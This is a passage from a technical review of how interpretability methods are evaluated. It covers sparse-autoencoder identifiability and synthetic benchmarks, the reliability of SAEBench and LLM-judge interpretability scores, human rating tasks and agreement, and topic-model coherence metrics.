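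Garfinkle and Hillar also allowed for imperfect reconstruction. If the reconstruction error is below a limit, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the reconstruction error. Above the limit, a dictionary can lose features. Suppose 100 perpendicular features are active one at a time, equally often and at strength 1. A dictionary that replaces two of them with a single latent halfway between them still has an explained variance of 0.99. The limit applies to the largest error on any activation, so a high average like this one isn't enough to meet it.

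The theorem's guarantee also depends on the size of the dictionary. In the grid example, the theorem guarantees only 90 features instead of 100 if there are ten spare latents. If there are fewer latents than true features, no dictionary can meet the accuracy limit.

### Uniqueness without sparsity

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, asked a similar question about image models, but without assuming sparsity. They call a discovery method identifiable if it provably returns the concepts that generated the images, up to order and scale. Two classical methods do this using the statistics of the concepts, and two new ones use the way each concept changes the image.

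| Method | Condition on the concepts | Condition on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Their directions are perpendicular |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, and at most one follows a bell curve | Their directions can be at any angle |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Each changes different pixels | It responds only to changes that the concepts cause |
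| Independent mechanisms | Their effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and the relative sizes of these effects vary between images | The same |

Bell curves are excluded because two independent bell-shaped concepts with equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same from every angle, so no pair of directions stands out. The square of French and legal texts has corners, so its directions can be told apart. With enough data, ICA would recover "French" and "law", the two concepts that scored lower on the silhouette than their combinations. But all four guarantees assume exactly as many concepts as dimensions, so none covers superposition.

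Leemann and colleagues tested the new methods on simple artificial images. When the images met only one method's conditions, that method recovered the concepts perfectly and the other failed. They then trained a classifier on pictures of coloured shapes, where the conditions held only roughly. ICA scored 0.65 out of 1 when the concepts were uncorrelated, but only 0.31 when floor and background colour were correlated. The method based on disjoint mechanisms scored 0.39 on the correlated data. The two new methods use the network's gradients, so they are not strictly internal criteria.

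### What researchers can check on a real model

On a language model, researchers can measure the reconstruction error, L0, the overlap between decoder directions, and how often latents are active together. Garfinkle and Hillar note that researchers could also test whether a proposed dictionary meets the conditions of their theorem. If it does, any other dictionary of the same size that fits the data as well with the same sparsity must be nearly identical.

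Nobody knows an efficient way to run this test in general. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents with k = 32 active at a time, checking the condition on combinations directly would involve more than 10¹⁸⁰ sets of 64 latents. A much quicker test, which is sufficient but not necessary, is to check that every pair of directions has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.016 here. Even random directions fail this test, because with 16,384 of them in 768 dimensions, each direction's nearest neighbor typically has a similarity of about 0.15.

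Other conditions concern the true features, so researchers cannot check them directly. They don't know how many features a language model has, whether each is a fixed direction, or whether the features occur in enough different combinations. A dictionary could pass every available test and still be wrong because the model has many more features than the dictionary has latents.

The theorems also apply only to a dictionary that fits the data, and training may not find one. Finding the best sparse dictionary is computationally intractable in general, and the reconstructions real autoencoders produce are well short of perfect. The theorems don't guarantee that an autoencoder's dictionary is close to the true one, so researchers have to test this by experiment.

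### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues ran such an experiment with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions. Each feature had a random direction, and about 20 were active in each synthetic activation. They gave the autoencoders ideal settings, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They compared each true feature with the latent closest to it in direction.

The study covered four architectures: JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. TopK kept exactly 20 latents active for each activation. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch, so some activations can use more than others. Matryoshka autoencoders contain nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones have to reconstruct the activations without the remaining latents.

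In the simplest version, every feature was equally frequent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. There are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 latents from 3,200, so even a wrong dictionary can contain a combination close to most activations.

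TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the same data. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict rule that a fixed number of features is active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The data followed this rule only approximately, since the number of active features usually varied between about 15 and 25.

They then made the frequencies more realistic, with the most common features active in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four architectures now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in recovery.

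Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, which helps explain the high scores. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An autoencoder can therefore miss most of the features and still reconstruct most of the activity. A feature that is active once in 100,000 activations accounts for about one two-millionth of the total activity, so missing it has almost no effect on the score.

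TopK's near-perfect recovery in one synthetic setting is weak evidence about how well it works on a real model. When Korznikov and colleagues trained it on Gemma's activations, its scores were close to those of versions with frozen random parts. The same was true of the other architectures. They concluded that TopK's advantage came from the simplified data, though the Gemma test cannot directly show how many true features TopK recovered.

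### Adding correlations and hierarchy

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger and more realistic synthetic test. The test has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" only when "animal" is. Features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", are never active together.

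They recommend autoencoders with only 4,096 latents because they believe that autoencoders for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. The uniqueness theorem therefore does not apply to this test. A dictionary that is too small can reduce its average error by mixing several features in one latent, so the training objective rewards wrong directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured recovery in two ways. One was the average cosine similarity between latents and true features after matching them one-to-one. The other was an F1 score, which is 1 if each latent is active exactly when its matched feature is. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both measures, despite poor reconstruction. Their highest F1 was 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that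 the autoencoders did not separate.

The Matching Pursuit architecture reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. It chooses the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less well, while the other architectures' reconstructions got worse. They concluded that Matching Pursuit was exploiting accidental overlaps between features. Stronger correlations between features also raised explained variance for every architecture except Matryoshka, while F1 fell slightly.

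Reconstruction sometimes tracks recovery more closely. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, each at two levels of sparsity. Across these eight results, higher explained variance almost always went with better recovery (rank correlation 0.98). The absolute values were still misleading. One BatchTopK autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, but the average similarity between true and learned features was only 0.32. Matryoshka recovered the features worst in this comparison, although it had done best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. The two studies used different levels of sparsity and different measures of recovery, so it is unclear why they disagree.

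### Repeatable scores and valid scores

If reconstruction can mislead, researchers need other ways to compare autoencoders, and most use the metrics in SAEBench. Chanin tested whether six of these metrics give consistent results when repeated, distinguish between similar autoencoders, and agree with the true features on synthetic data.

Five of the six tests use labelled data. Two of these are versions of sparse probing, one with 5 datasets and a newer one with 113. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as profession and gender. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the confusion disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and checks that classifiers for other professions still work. Causal editing intervenes on the language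 model and uses lists of known facts. Automated interpretability needs no labels but depends on a language-model judge.

To measure repeatability, Chanin ran each metric five times on the same autoencoder with different seeds. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The last column shows the rank correlation between each metric and the recovery of true features, measured by cosine similarity, across 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench.

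| Metric | Variation between runs | Correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 1.2% | +0.70 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.2% | Not tested separately |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 4.4% | +0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 6.2% | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 39% | −0.03 |
| Causal editing | 0.2% | Not testable |
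| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | Not testable |

The last two metrics need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could not test them on synthetic activations.

Small percentages can still matter, because competing autoencoders often have similar scores. For the first metric in the table, Chanin calculates that two single-run scores must be at least 0.035 apart to differ reliably. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of only 0.03 in sparse probing between fully trained autoencoders and the best frozen ones, although they averaged three training runs, which reduces noise.

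Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, with three seeds for each, to test whether the metrics could tell similar autoencoders apart. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than noise. Four were basic measures such as explained variance, two came from the larger probing test, and one measured causal editing. Explained variance gave the same ranking for every seed. Nine scores ranked a different variant first for each seed, which is no better than choosing at random.

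Explained variance is therefore one of the most repeatable scores available, but Matching Pursuit shows that it can still favour the wrong dictionary. Chanin points out more generally that an arbitrary function of the latents could pass the first two tests if it always gave the same answer. In one experiment, he shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of an autoencoder for Gemma, so that every latent had the wrong direction. The larger probing test still scored 0.881 and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, because neither uses the decoder. Causal editing fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

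On validity, sparse probing did best of the three metrics that Chanin could test. Its correlation was +0.70 with one latent, which is high enough to be useful, but fell to +0.49 with 16. With 16 latents, the test was too easy to separate good autoencoders from mediocre ones. Almost all of them classified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

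The spurious correlation removal metric ranked a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at the standard setting of 10 latents removed. With 500 removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse. On Gemma, scores for this metric and for targeted probe perturbation also fell during training with 500 latents removed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

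Sparse probing can't replace human judgment here, because someone has to choose and label the concepts first. It can show that a dictionary contains a latent for French text, but it can't test a latent for a concept that nobody has labeled.

### How closely synthetic data resemble a language model

All these validity figures depend on how realistic the synthetic data are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns found in real language models. For example, in both cases Matryoshka autoencoders do well at probing despite poor reconstruction, and classifiers trained with labels outperform latents. But the synthetic data could still differ from a language model in other ways.

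Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list several ways synthetic data may differ from real models. Some real concepts may not be single directions, and real correlations are more complicated than random ones. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap, so researchers have to guess these settings. In SynthSAEBench, a feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is equivalent to a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. In Korznikov and colleagues' data the similarity is about 0.35, so those features are much harder to separate.

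Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an architecture is unlikely to work on a language model if it fails on synthetic data that meet its central assumption, that features are fixed directions. This is reasonable, but synthetic data can also be harder than data from a real model. For example, a trained network might keep features that often occur together further apart than random directions would be, so a failure caused by extreme crowding in synthetic data might not occur in a real model.

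The correlations in the audit also depend on assumptions about the synthetic data. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the data, in which features were rarer, more frequent, or more variable in strength. The correlation ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 for the spurious correlation removal test with 10 latents, and from 0 to 1 for sparse probing with 16 latents. Each figure comes from only five trained autoencoders, so some of the spread is noise. Chanin attributes the 0 to an irregular relationship between sparsity and recovery in that variant, rather than to a fault in the probing test. Even so, a researcher can't apply any of these correlations to Gemma without knowing which variant Gemma resembles most.

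## How people and language models rate concepts

People can judge whether a candidate concept from a real model makes sense to them. Many researchers treat these judgments as the standard that automatic scores should match. But "makes sense" can mean several things, and the result depends on the task the raters are given.

### Four rating tasks

The most direct task is to name what the members of a cluster have in common. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, grouped about 210,000 word activations from BERT's last layer into 1,000 clusters and gave a random 279 of them to three annotators. The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, alongside the sentences the words came from. They first answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" to whether the cluster was meaningful, and then chose or invented a label. A label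 could combine several properties, so a cluster of German footballers' first names, all at the start of a sentence, would get tags for the country, the sport, the type of name and the position in the sentence.

After settling their disagreements, they judged 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) meaningful. Existing categories would have missed many of these. Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with ten sets of standard linguistic categories, counting a match if 90% of a cluster's words shared a tag. The best set, parts of speech, matched only 30% of the clusters. One cluster contained decimals used as percentages and another contained decimals used for sums of money, but the standard tag for both is "number".

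A determined rater can find something in common in almost any group of words, so naming has no fixed chance level. Researchers have to measure that level by including random groups among those they ask raters to name.

In the intruder task, the rater sees several examples that activate a candidate concept and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. With five examples in total, guessing is right 20% of the time. The task measures whether the activating examples share something recognisable, without requiring the rater to put it into words. It was first used with topic models, where the intruder was a single word.

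Researchers who study image networks often show people images that activate a unit, then ask which of two new images also activates it strongly. This tests whether people can predict a new case. Guessing is right half the time, more often than in the intruder task, so each answer is less informative. A guesser gets five or more of ten intruder trials right only about 3% of the time, but gets eight or more of ten two-image trials right about 5% of the time.

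Finally, raters can score clarity on a scale. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two language models as raters, but people could follow the same instructions. Each model read the 15 texts that activated a latent most strongly, scored them from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (a clear theme), and proposed a label of up to three words or answered "no clear concept". The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.74. A scale has no fixed chance level either, and one rater may give a 3 where another would give a 4. The score measures how clear the pattern seems, not whether it predicts anything.

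### Agreement between raters

If raters disagree about a concept, their ratings are a poor standard for anything else. The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answer occurs. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Dalvi and colleagues report average agreement of 91.7% on whether a cluster was meaningful, but a kappa of only 0.61. The figures differ so much because most of the answers were yes. Two people who each said yes to a random 87% of the clusters would agree on about 77% of them by chance.

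Even 0.61 is probably too high, because it measures each annotator's agreement with the final label, which that annotator's own answer helped decide, rather than with the other annotators. If the final label was a majority vote, two annotators would have agreed on only about 83% of the clusters, and kappa would be below 0.3.

Raters can also agree and be wrong. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared clustering with a new method that assigns each activation to one of a fixed set of learned vectors. They found the word that most influenced the model's prediction in each of 19 sentences from film reviews, then made a word cloud of the concept each method assigned to that word. Fourteen annotators, who saw only the word clouds, guessed whether the model had classified the sentence as positive or negative and rated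 their confidence from 1 to 10.

| | New method | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.864 | 0.59 |
| Correct guesses | 78.2% | 54.1% |
| Average confidence | 8.4 | 6.0 |

For clustering, the annotators' guesses were barely better than chance, yet they agreed with one another moderately well. If they guessed positive and negative about equally often, a kappa of 0.59 means that two annotators gave the same answer about 80% of the time. The word clouds gave them a shared impression that was wrong almost as often as it was right. They did much better with the new method, but they must still have been almost unanimously wrong on about four of the 19 sentences. Garg and colleagues could discover this only because they had the model's predictions to check the guesses against. When raters judge whether a cluster is meaningful, there is usually no known answer to check their judgments against.

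### Language models as judges

People are too slow to rate thousands of latents, so researchers now give most of the work to language models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. One model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the latent is active, and the researchers average the results over many latents. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score. There are three common versions:

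- In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the latent is on every token. The score is the correlation with the real activations, so guessing gives about 0.
- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and says which ones activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Researchers often score detection and fuzzing by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of other passages that it rejects. On a test with 20 activating passages and 5 others, a scorer that accepts everything is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the chance level.

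Studies comparing language models with people have reached quite different results. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the explainer's and scorer's work on 30 latents, and their individual predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. The correlation between the scores was lower, at 0.74. Each person made only about 15 predictions per latent, so a single disagreement could reorder latents with similar scores. In a small blind test, *RouterInterp* (2026) found no significant difference between how often people agreed with a language model and how often they agreed with each other. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated explanations of 40 latents. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.87 with each other, and of 0.81 and 0.78 with the automatic system's.

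*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports a less reassuring comparison. A language model and a panel of three psychologists separately judged whether each of 723 candidates was valid. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138, with both accepting 103. The model accepted about 75% of the psychologists' choices, but they rejected 64% of its choices. These figures give a kappa of about 0.31. The task was vaguer than predicting where a latent is active, which may explain part of the difference.

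Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, object that the usual procedure is circular, because language models both write the descriptions and grade them. If both models overlook the same thing, the mistake goes unnoticed. A low score is also ambiguous, because it can result from a bad description or from a latent that doesn't represent a coherent concept. A latent that is active on misspellings such as "freind" and "adress" might score low because the explainer looks for a common topic and describes the latent badly. Another might score low because it is active on unrelated texts that no description could cover.

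### How much depends on the test

Automated scores also change when researchers repeat the test on the same latents. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger open model, with about 250 latents per experiment. They used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variation between latents / (variation between latents + variation within each latent)

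Variation within a latent is how much its score changes when the test is repeated. An ICC near 1 means that each latent's score stays about the same, and one near 0 means that the differences between latents are mostly noise. When the researchers changed only the random choice of example texts, the ICC for detection was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. For simulation it was slightly below zero on both. The ten best latents with one draw of texts overlapped with the ten best from another draw about as much as two random sets of ten would.

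The average over all latents varied much less. On Pythia, average detection scores ranged only from 0.66 to 0.69 across four collections of text. An automated score is therefore more reliable for describing a whole dictionary than for picking individual latents. Comparisons between dictionaries also need care, because van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of texts, explainer and wording together affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did.

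A scorer might also do well without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. The software that built these tests marked an average of 1.9 tokens in activating passages and 3.6 in non-activating ones. A rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. This rule required the number of marks in the non-activating passages, but a version that derived that number from the marks still scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

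The language models weren't necessarily counting marks, because one model's score stayed almost the same when Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had similar marks. Chen concludes that a high score on these tests is weak evidence about the description by itself, but that published rankings of dictionaries may still be right. A more direct check is to give the scorer another latent's description. On newly selected text, one commercial model's simulations correlated at 0.33 with the real activations when it had the right description, and at 0.01 when it had the wrong one.

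### Spotting intruders without descriptions

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) avoid the problem of bad descriptions by not using descriptions. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't, even if the person can't describe the difference.

They tested this on autoencoders for four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with only 135 million parameters. Each trial had five 32-token excerpts, four that activated a latent and an intruder that activated only other latents. They marked the tokens on which the latent was active in the four activating excerpts, and about as many random tokens in the intruder. They sorted each latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength and took all four activating excerpts from the same group.

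People found the intruder 64% of the time across 105 latents, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When the excerpts came from the strongest group, they found it 78% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Most of the latents therefore had a pattern that people could recognise, but looking only at the strongest examples would have made the patterns seem clearer than they were.

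The raters were Paulo and Belrose, who had designed the task and seen many latents before, so other people might do worse. In a smaller test with 40 latents and three to five trials for each, the correlation between two raters was 0.87, which is high for so few trials. But two experts who work together may share habits that an outsider lacks.

Paulo and Belrose then gave the task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. Across the 105 latents, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human raters' accuracy. The people usually scored higher, which Paulo and Belrose consider a good sign that the model wasn't using obscure patterns that people can't see. A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human scores. The human scores are noisy. With 15 trials, the measured accuracy of a rater whose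 true accuracy is 64% will typically be off by about 12 percentage points, so the underlying agreement with Claude could be higher than 0.83.

The random marks may have made the task easier. Chen found that in the GPT-2 fuzzing tests, a rule based only on whether the marks formed one unbroken stretch reached 0.924, because random marks tend to be scattered. The same clue could help people and language models spot some intruders.

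In another version, all five excerpts activated the latent, but one came from a different strength group. When four excerpts came from the strongest group and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. If each latent responded to a single concept regardless of strength, the model could only have guessed. Weak activations can therefore mean something different from strong ones, and a name based on the strongest examples may not fit the rest.

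Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper score that replaces the language model with a small embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. For a new text q, it compares the average cosine similarity to activating texts e⁺ with the average similarity to other texts e⁻:

Δ(q) = average cos(q, e⁺) − average cos(q, e⁻)

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6 to two activating texts, and 0.3 and 0.1 to two others, Δ is the difference between the means, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The latent's score is the probability that an activating text has a higher Δ than a non-activating one, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

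The table shows how closely each automatic score followed human accuracy at finding intruders. These are ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations.

| Automatic score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Embedding score, after extra training | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder task with a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |
| Embedding score, without extra training | 0.42 |

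The first three are too close to rank. According to the paper's conclusion, the embedding score matches human judgment less closely than the language model's intruder score does, but the paper's table shows the reverse. The extra training made the biggest difference. It used about 300 latents from another model, all of which had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. Because the embedding model was trained on examples that language models had already scored highly, its score isn't independent of theirs.

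The low figure for detection matters because SAEBench bases its automated interpretability score on detection. Van der Ben and colleagues found detection to be the most stable of their four scores and fuzzing unreliable, yet fuzzing agrees better with people. Part of this gap in agreement may arise because raters see marked tokens in fuzzing and the intruder task but not in detection.

### Patterns that vanish on other data

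Raters can agree on a real pattern and still be wrong about what a network represents. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. On Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to the meanings of song titles. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

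To find out how common this was, they gave annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen the sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in the activation space, and others contained sentences picked at random. Two annotators looked at each set.

| Ten sentences from | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
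|---|---|---|
| The top of a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| The top of a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| A random selection | 14% | 38% |

Most of the patterns were real, since the annotators saw far fewer in randomly selected text. But they found as many patterns for random directions as for neurons, so the patterns were no evidence that individual neurons in BERT have particular functions. Neurons also averaged about 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections of text.

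Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a group of related ones. A different collection of sentences fills a different part of the space, so another group appears at the far end. The annotators also contributed, with one finding an average of 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56.

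The researchers recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets. Latents may fare better than these neurons, because a latent is inactive on most text, while every sentence has some position along a neuron's direction. Paulo and Belrose's raters found intruders more often than chance even when the excerpts activated the latent only weakly. But all the excerpts came from the autoencoder's training text, so the test couldn't detect patterns that disappear in other text.

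### Texts that a latent misses

A description can fit every example that raters see and still be too broad. Suppose a latent activates on some requests for help with a crime but not on others. All the activating examples would fit the name "harmful requests", but a safety team that used the latent to detect such requests would miss those that don't activate it.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, but no description of the latent, and asked it to write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. If two of the ten do, its sensitivity is 0.2.

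In one study of a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 latents had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less, so a latent with a good score usually responds to similar texts. But the score can't identify the exceptions. The test compares activating texts mostly with random ones, which rarely contain the concept, so it seldom includes a text that the latent should have responded to but didn't.

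To check whether the new texts were similar enough to a latent's real examples, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. The raters called 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. At least some of the raters were again members of the research team, though the blinding limits the bias.

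The study probably understates the problem, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that stopped responding when the texts were shortened. In the largest dictionaries, this removed 79% of the latents.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents in TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 still activated on paraphrases of the texts that had activated them. As dictionary size and the number of latents allowed to be active at once both increased, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common latents stayed above 0.95. Rare latents are often only just strong enough to stay active, so a small change in wording can switch them off.

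When Huang and colleagues varied dictionary size and the number of active latents separately, almost all of the loss in sensitivity came from allowing more active latents. Sensitivity fell from 0.645 with 32 active latents to 0.497 with 128, although reconstruction improved. Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, and allowing more active latents raised it. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues looked specifically at rare latents or because they used paraphrases. They also point out that a latent may legitimately represent wording, in which case it should switch off when the wording changes.

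### Concepts that people cannot name

People can also reject a concept that the network does represent. Dalvi and colleagues accept that BERT may group words by relations that people can't comprehend. Some of the 36 clusters that their annotators rejected could be of this kind and the others noise, but annotators would rate both the same way. The intruder task helps when people can see a pattern but can't describe it, though not when they can't see it at all.

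One reply is that the whole aim of interpretability research is to let people understand and check AI systems. On this view, a latent that nobody can understand has failed, even if it describes the network accurately. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and trust language-model judges only as far as those judges agree with people. Kim and colleagues likewise want human judgment in the process because a person can be held accountable for it.

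The argument is convincing for a researcher deciding which latents to show an auditor. It is weaker for the auditor, who wants to know what the model is doing, including the parts that are hard to understand. If an auditor discards the 36 rejected clusters, the remaining list is easier to read, but BERT may still depend on those clusters.

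## Whether label-free scores predict human ratings

Human ratings are expensive, so a cheaper score that predicted them would be useful, even though the ratings are imperfect. Researchers first tested this idea on topic models, which search for themes in collections of documents. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The most likely words in one topic might be "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". A reader can see that the topic is art, but the algorithm has only found words that tend to occur in the same documents.

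### Better predictions, worse topics

Researchers used to compare topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability a trained model assigns to the words in documents excluded from training. It is usually reported as an average log probability per word, and higher is better. Like explained variance for a sparse autoencoder, it measures how well the model fits the data, regardless of what the model's parts mean.

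Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, compared this measure with human judgment. They trained three types of topic model on 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Eight online workers then saw the five most likely words in a topic mixed with one intruder and tried to pick the intruder, which a random guess would get right one time in six. In a second task, workers read the start of a document and picked which of four topics the model had not assigned to it.

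The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, had the highest likelihood in three of six comparisons. It did best in five of the six on a related measure of prediction, but its topics did worst when people evaluated them. People also tended to find intruding words less accurately as likelihood rose, because models with more topics predicted better but split the themes more finely. In one poor topic, seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder among "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", although it was one of the topic's own top words.

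The gains in likelihood were small. For latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model, going from 50 to 150 topics on the newspaper articles raised the typical probability of a word from about 1 in 1,510 to 1 in 1,400. The correlated model may also have been at a disadvantage, because an intruder taken from a closely related topic is harder to spot. But that doesn't explain why accuracy also fell as likelihood rose in the other models.

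### Coherence and obscure words

Researchers then looked for a score closer to what people notice. They settled on coherence, which measures how often a topic's top words appear near one another in a large body of text. The usual version is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words it is

NPMI = log [P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) P(w₂))] / −log P(w₁, w₂)

Here P(w₁) is the chance that a short stretch of text, often ten words long, contains the first word, and P(w₁, w₂) is the chance that it contains both. Suppose each word appears in 1% of stretches. If the two words were unrelated, both would appear in 0.01% of stretches, and NPMI would be 0. If both appear in 0.1% of stretches, ten times as often as unrelated words would, NPMI is log 10 / log 1,000, or about 0.33. If the words always appear together, it is 1. A topic's coherence is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words.

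A 2014 study found that the coherence score NPMI agreed fairly well with human judgments, and developers largely stopped consulting people. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers on newer, neural topic models. All 40 claimed better coherence, but none included a systematic human evaluation. The 2014 evidence came from older models, so nobody knew whether it applied to the neural ones.

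One study tested whether label-free scores predict human ratings by comparing LDA with two neural topic models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and New York Times articles. It tried 164 settings for each type of model and kept the version with the highest NPMI, a label-free score. At least 15 online workers then judged each of 40 topics per dataset, either by rating it from 1 to 3 or by looking for a word that didn't belong.

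D-VAE clearly had the highest NPMI, and LDA came second. People did slightly better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics but gave LDA's topics higher ratings. Across topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and the human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the texts used to count words. An individual worker's scores correlated with those of the other workers at 0.75 on average.

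Hoyle and colleagues also tested how often NPMI would mislead someone choosing between models. They repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics from the full collection and treated each set as the output of a different model. In 31–48% of the cases where NPMI differed significantly between the sets, the human scores did not. For another coherence score, the lowest rate was 19%.

Some of their examples from the newspaper articles show why the scores disagree:

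| Top words | NPMI | Rating out of 3 | Workers who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr, 9mo, nyse, outst, dec | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker, weeks | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |

The abbreviations in the first row come from company earnings reports. NPMI is high for obscure groups like this one because the terms nearly always appear together. Workers said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only about 70% for D-VAE. D-VAE's human scores rose when the researchers excluded people who didn't know the words, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

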